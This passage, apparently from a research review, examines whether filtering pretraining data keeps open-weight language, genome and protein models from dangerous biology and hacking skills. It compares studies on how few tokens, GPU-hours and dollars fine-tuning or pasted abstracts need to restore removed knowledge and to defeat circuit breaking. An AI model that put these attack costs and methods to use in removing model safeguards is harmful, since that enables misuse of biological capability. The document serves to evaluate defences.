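| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
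| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. DETER damaged the model's biology knowledge more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering. The results also depended heavily on the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, which keeps running statistics from previous steps. When the ordinary and reverse steps shared those statistics, the model seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, but an attack recovered nearly all of the difference within its first few steps. A developer who tested the finished model without attacking it would therefore have chosen the worse version.

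The protection is still weak in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens, and every method they tried failed within their attack budget. When they continued the attack, DETER's lead over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared by the end.

### Sixteen papers or 300 million tokens

Filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in *DETER* and had not fully failed after 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, a difference of about three thousandfold. Most of it probably comes from what the researchers counted as recovery. For Glarou and Jaggi, the cost of recovery is

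$$N = \min\{\,n : \ell(\theta_n) \le \ell(\theta_{\text{unfiltered}})\,\}$$

where $\theta_n$ is the model after fine-tuning on $n$ tokens and $\ell$ is its loss on PubMed papers it has not seen. The 305 million tokens are not a value of $N$ at all. They are the length of an attack that ended before the filtered models caught up, and O'Brien and colleagues measured catching up by exam answers instead of loss.

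Loss can fall without the model learning many facts. At the average length of the papers in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. That is too few to replace the medicine in a fifth of a training corpus, but enough to teach a model how medical papers are written, which makes the next word easier to predict. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so it wasn't much better at predicting that style to begin with.

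The Wikipedia experiment supports this explanation. Shilov and colleagues also used loss, on a model a quarter the size, yet their filtered model needed at least 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology articles, and they tested it on other articles of the same kind. The filtered model already knew Wikipedia's style from the non-biology articles, so it could not catch up by learning the style. It had to train on well over half as much biology as the unfiltered model had.

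The *Deep Ignorance* models also had nearly seven times as many parameters as the largest in *DETER* and trained on more than 25 times as much text. Medicine, the subject Glarou and Jaggi filtered out, is broad and overlaps with the biology they kept, so their filtered model started with much of the medical vocabulary. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

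The same differences affect how far ahead of unlearning filtering appears to be:

| Study | Measure of recovery | Compared with | Advantage of document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology exam | Circuit breaking and earlier safeguards | More than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia biology | RMU | 6.5 to 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Loss on PubMed papers | RMU | 1.5 times |

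The tenfold figure is therefore not a measurement against RMU, and Rathi and Radford, who did compare the two, found a much smaller advantage for document filtering. This may again be partly due to the use of PubMed loss. Their document filter was also less strict, because they set it to balance missed documents against false alarms, while O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to miss almost nothing. In the same experiment, loss masking had a threefold advantage over RMU and token removal a thirteenfold one, so how thoroughly a developer filters seems to matter about as much as whether they filter at all. RMU also fell further behind every kind of filtering as the models grew.

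Filtering did better in all three comparisons, and I trust that ranking more than any of the multiples. The exam is the more relevant measure because an attacker wants correct facts, but none of these studies used an exam to compare RMU and filtering under the same attack.

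## How cheaply can a filtered model regain what was left out?

An attacker can give a filtered model the missing facts by training the model on them or by putting them in the prompt. Prompting takes fewer resources, and a test in *Deep Ignorance* shows that it works. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without a paper's abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, which shows that filtering had removed facts about pathogens but left the models able to understand text about them.

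Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely closed this gap. Models with both safeguards failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so circuit breaking apparently works on a pasted abstract as well as on a question. The combination also held up better against prompts that began with 16 example questions with answers, against which filtering alone had been weaker than circuit breaking.

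O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts. No model resisted this combined attack, whatever its safeguards. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, and nothing then prevents the model from using the abstracts.

The questions were deliberately easy, so the test does not show that a filtered model could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan. But doing so depends on general ability, which filtering is meant to preserve.

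### The price of the fine-tuning attack

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours of fine-tuning on two GPUs. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs, so one run takes about 10 GPU-hours and costs about $50 at $5 per GPU-hour. The original wording could also mean 17 hours for each run, which would raise the cost of one run to about $170.

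The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model, though Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers lack both. It also covers only a partial recovery, because the attack ended before the filtered models caught up, although they describe the sum as enough to reverse the safeguard. The cost of the remaining recovery is unknown.

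Larger models cost more to retrain because each token takes more computation. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so training it on the same amount of text might cost around $20,000. The computing cost should be lower than that, because K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a model that size needs a large cluster and people who can run one. These demands would put off a casual user, but probably not an organised group.

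### Models trained on genomes and proteins

Someone attacking a language model may find good training text harder to obtain than computing time, but most of the data for models of biological sequences is already public. These models learn from DNA or amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or to design new sequences. They are usually open-weight and much smaller than leading language models, and filtering is their developers' usual safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

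Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and kept 12 more for testing. They fine-tuned a comparison copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next letter of a genome better. Median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the 110 training genomes, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on the 12 unseen ones. The comparison copy reached 3.73 on the unseen genomes, and the difference between the two copies was small enough to be due to chance. Most of what the model learned was therefore specific to the genomes it had trained on.

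Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, although it had never been trained on that virus. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 for a specialised tool. This modest recovery may understate what is possible, because to save computing power they had cut the length of DNA the model could process at once from a million letters to 4,096.

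Recovery was much faster when the training and test viruses were close relatives. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the same version of Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, a set of tests they introduced in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned the model on all but one species in a genus of viruses. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 GPU-hours, it predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of the family, the model improved much less. In one of the two cases, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

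Another BioRiskEval test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements of their effects. Evo 2's average correlation with the measurements was 0.034, close to zero. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took 28.9 GPU-hours, the correlation rose to 0.164, near that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

Wei and colleagues reached almost the same correlation, 0.159, without retraining Evo 2. They fitted a simple probe to its internal activations, using a few thousand of the laboratory measurements, and concluded that the model already contained relevant knowledge despite the filter. Part of that score must come from the measurements, because a probe on Llama 3.1, a text model with no training on DNA sequences, reached about 0.10. The rest suggests that a model can learn something about excluded viruses from the genomes left in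 its training data. Wei and colleagues caution that all of these correlations are modest and that the model is "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

Neither Evo 2 study could measure how much ability the filter had removed, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training their own protein models, based on the ESM-2 design, with and without viral data at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data.

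Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because it prevented most of the improvement on viral proteins that came with size. On the mutation test, going from the smallest size to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 in the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 in a model trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both, so filtering had almost no effect on that improvement.

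Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then made the filtered models perform as well as the unfiltered ones. The largest model needed 12 to 20 GPU-hours, or $47 to $79, to predict missing parts of viral proteins as well as its unfiltered counterpart. The recovered models also matched the unfiltered ones after Maiwald and colleagues trained both further on laboratory measurements, with correlations on new viral tests differing by no more than 0.001.

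The $79 figure probably overstates the cost of recovery for the viruses that matter most. It comes from a test group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery on the "pathogens of concern" group took about a third as much computing.

The table puts the main attacks side by side. The cost for Evo 2 applies Maiwald and colleagues' rate of $4 per GPU-hour.

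| Study | Model | What fine-tuning restored | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Part of the lost score on a biology exam | 10 to 34 | $50 to $170 |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion | Ranking of mutations, to near the level of an unfiltered protein model | 28.9 | $116 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion | Prediction of viral proteins, in full | 12 to 20 | $47 to $79 |

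None of these figures includes the cost of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues think leaving it out is reasonable for proteins, where most of the data is public, but not necessarily for other subjects. They suggest controlling access to the data or the models as well. When they filtered out only some viral families, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families. This is encouraging for data controls, because it means the model had not learned much about those families from other viruses. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such controls would have to cover whole groups of related viruses, since a model can learn about one species from related ones. Data controls can't do much about sequences already in public databases, but they could help with new ones.

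### What recovery means for misuse

A model that predicts viral proteins as well as its unfiltered counterpart is not necessarily dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects their scores to biological risk. One way to better judge whether a language model is dangerous is to attack it with the strongest method available and then test how capable it is.

OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as capable in biology as they could. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let the model browse the web. Like the most successful attack in *Deep Ignorance*, this attack combined retraining with outside information.

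The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of biological capability. gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better test than an exam score because it measures what an attacker would end up with. But its result applies to one model at one time. The attacked version of gpt-oss was reassuring because it fell short of o3, but the best open-weight models are now only about three months behind the best closed ones. Comparing each release with the open models already available is also weak because every release can add a little capability and raise the baseline for the next.

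### Is filtering still worth doing?

In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues presented filtering as one useful layer of protection among several. O'Brien, who led the work, has since become more pessimistic. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, that he worried companies were treating it as a robust solution, and that his paper may have been too optimistic. He thought he should have said more about how filtering fails. He also withdrew the argument that a model adds little danger if its user can already find the right papers, because he felt it had relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to program, yet he gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. If biology is similar, someone who can find the right papers could still gain a lot from a model that reads and applies them.

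Biology may not be that similar to software, because a software agent can carry out the whole task, whereas a pathogen has to be grown and handled in a laboratory. But the case that filtering is insufficient doesn't depend on the analogy. The combined attack in *Deep Ignorance* beat every defence, and the sequence models show that full recovery can take little effort when the data is public.

O'Brien still thinks filtering has some value, because assembling a specialist dataset and running a training job is more work than removing a refusal, and some attackers will give up or make mistakes. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous material or reasoning about it when somebody supplies it. He believes this will take new science, not just larger versions of known techniques.

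### Could a capable model work out the missing facts?

Some critics argue that an attacker may not need to supply the dangerous information that was left out. Scientists worked it out once, and a sufficiently capable model might do so again from the general biology and chemistry it was trained on. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove so much science or reasoning ability that few people would want the model.

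A filtered model may struggle to work out what was left out, because many of the relevant facts are results of particular experiments. It can reason its way to a plausible guess about such a result, but it may need the experiment, or a report of it, to know whether the guess is right. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues also all found that filtering had more effect on larger models, among models of up to 5 billion parameters. If larger models could easily fill the gaps, filtering should have less effect on them.

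That evidence is useful but limited, because all of these models are tiny by current standards and the tests measured what they had absorbed in training, not what a leading model could work out over hours of reasoning with a search tool. Some evidence also suggests that permitted data can partly replace what a filter removes. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations in one set of tests and 33% in another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

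Anthropic's experience partly supports the critics. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, has said that removing only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he thought making it work would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic chose instead to rely on classifiers that screen conversations. Chen and colleagues were more hopeful in August 2025, when they reported a filtering experiment at the company.

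O'Brien replied that Wei had left out details needed to judge the result, such as how strict the filters were and which tests Anthropic had used. In his own work, replacing the removed documents with general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also suggested that a developer could train a filtered model for the public, then train a second copy on the missing material for registered scientists. An open-weight developer could do this if it kept the second copy on its own servers. It could not rely on conversation classifiers to protect the public model, because people who download the weights can run the model without them. Filtering can therefore be a poor choice for Anthropic but one of the few options for a developer that publishes its weights.

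### What developers do

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data. None had said precisely what they removed, how much there was, how they found it, or how they checked that the filter had worked.

The most prominent recent example concerns hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws,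 compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed about twice as often as that version but still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

How Moonshot built the model may explain why the reduction was not larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. If Moonshot did not also filter K3's original pretraining data, K3.1 Pro would have started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. The safeguard would then be closer to withholding further training on hacking than to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, and fine-tuning might undo it more easily.

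As Maier pointed out, the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report. Nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Even with the weights, outsiders would need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison, and publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the filter. The measures and scores AsiaOne reported concern only cybersecurity, so they don't show how much K3.1 Pro knows about dangerous biology.
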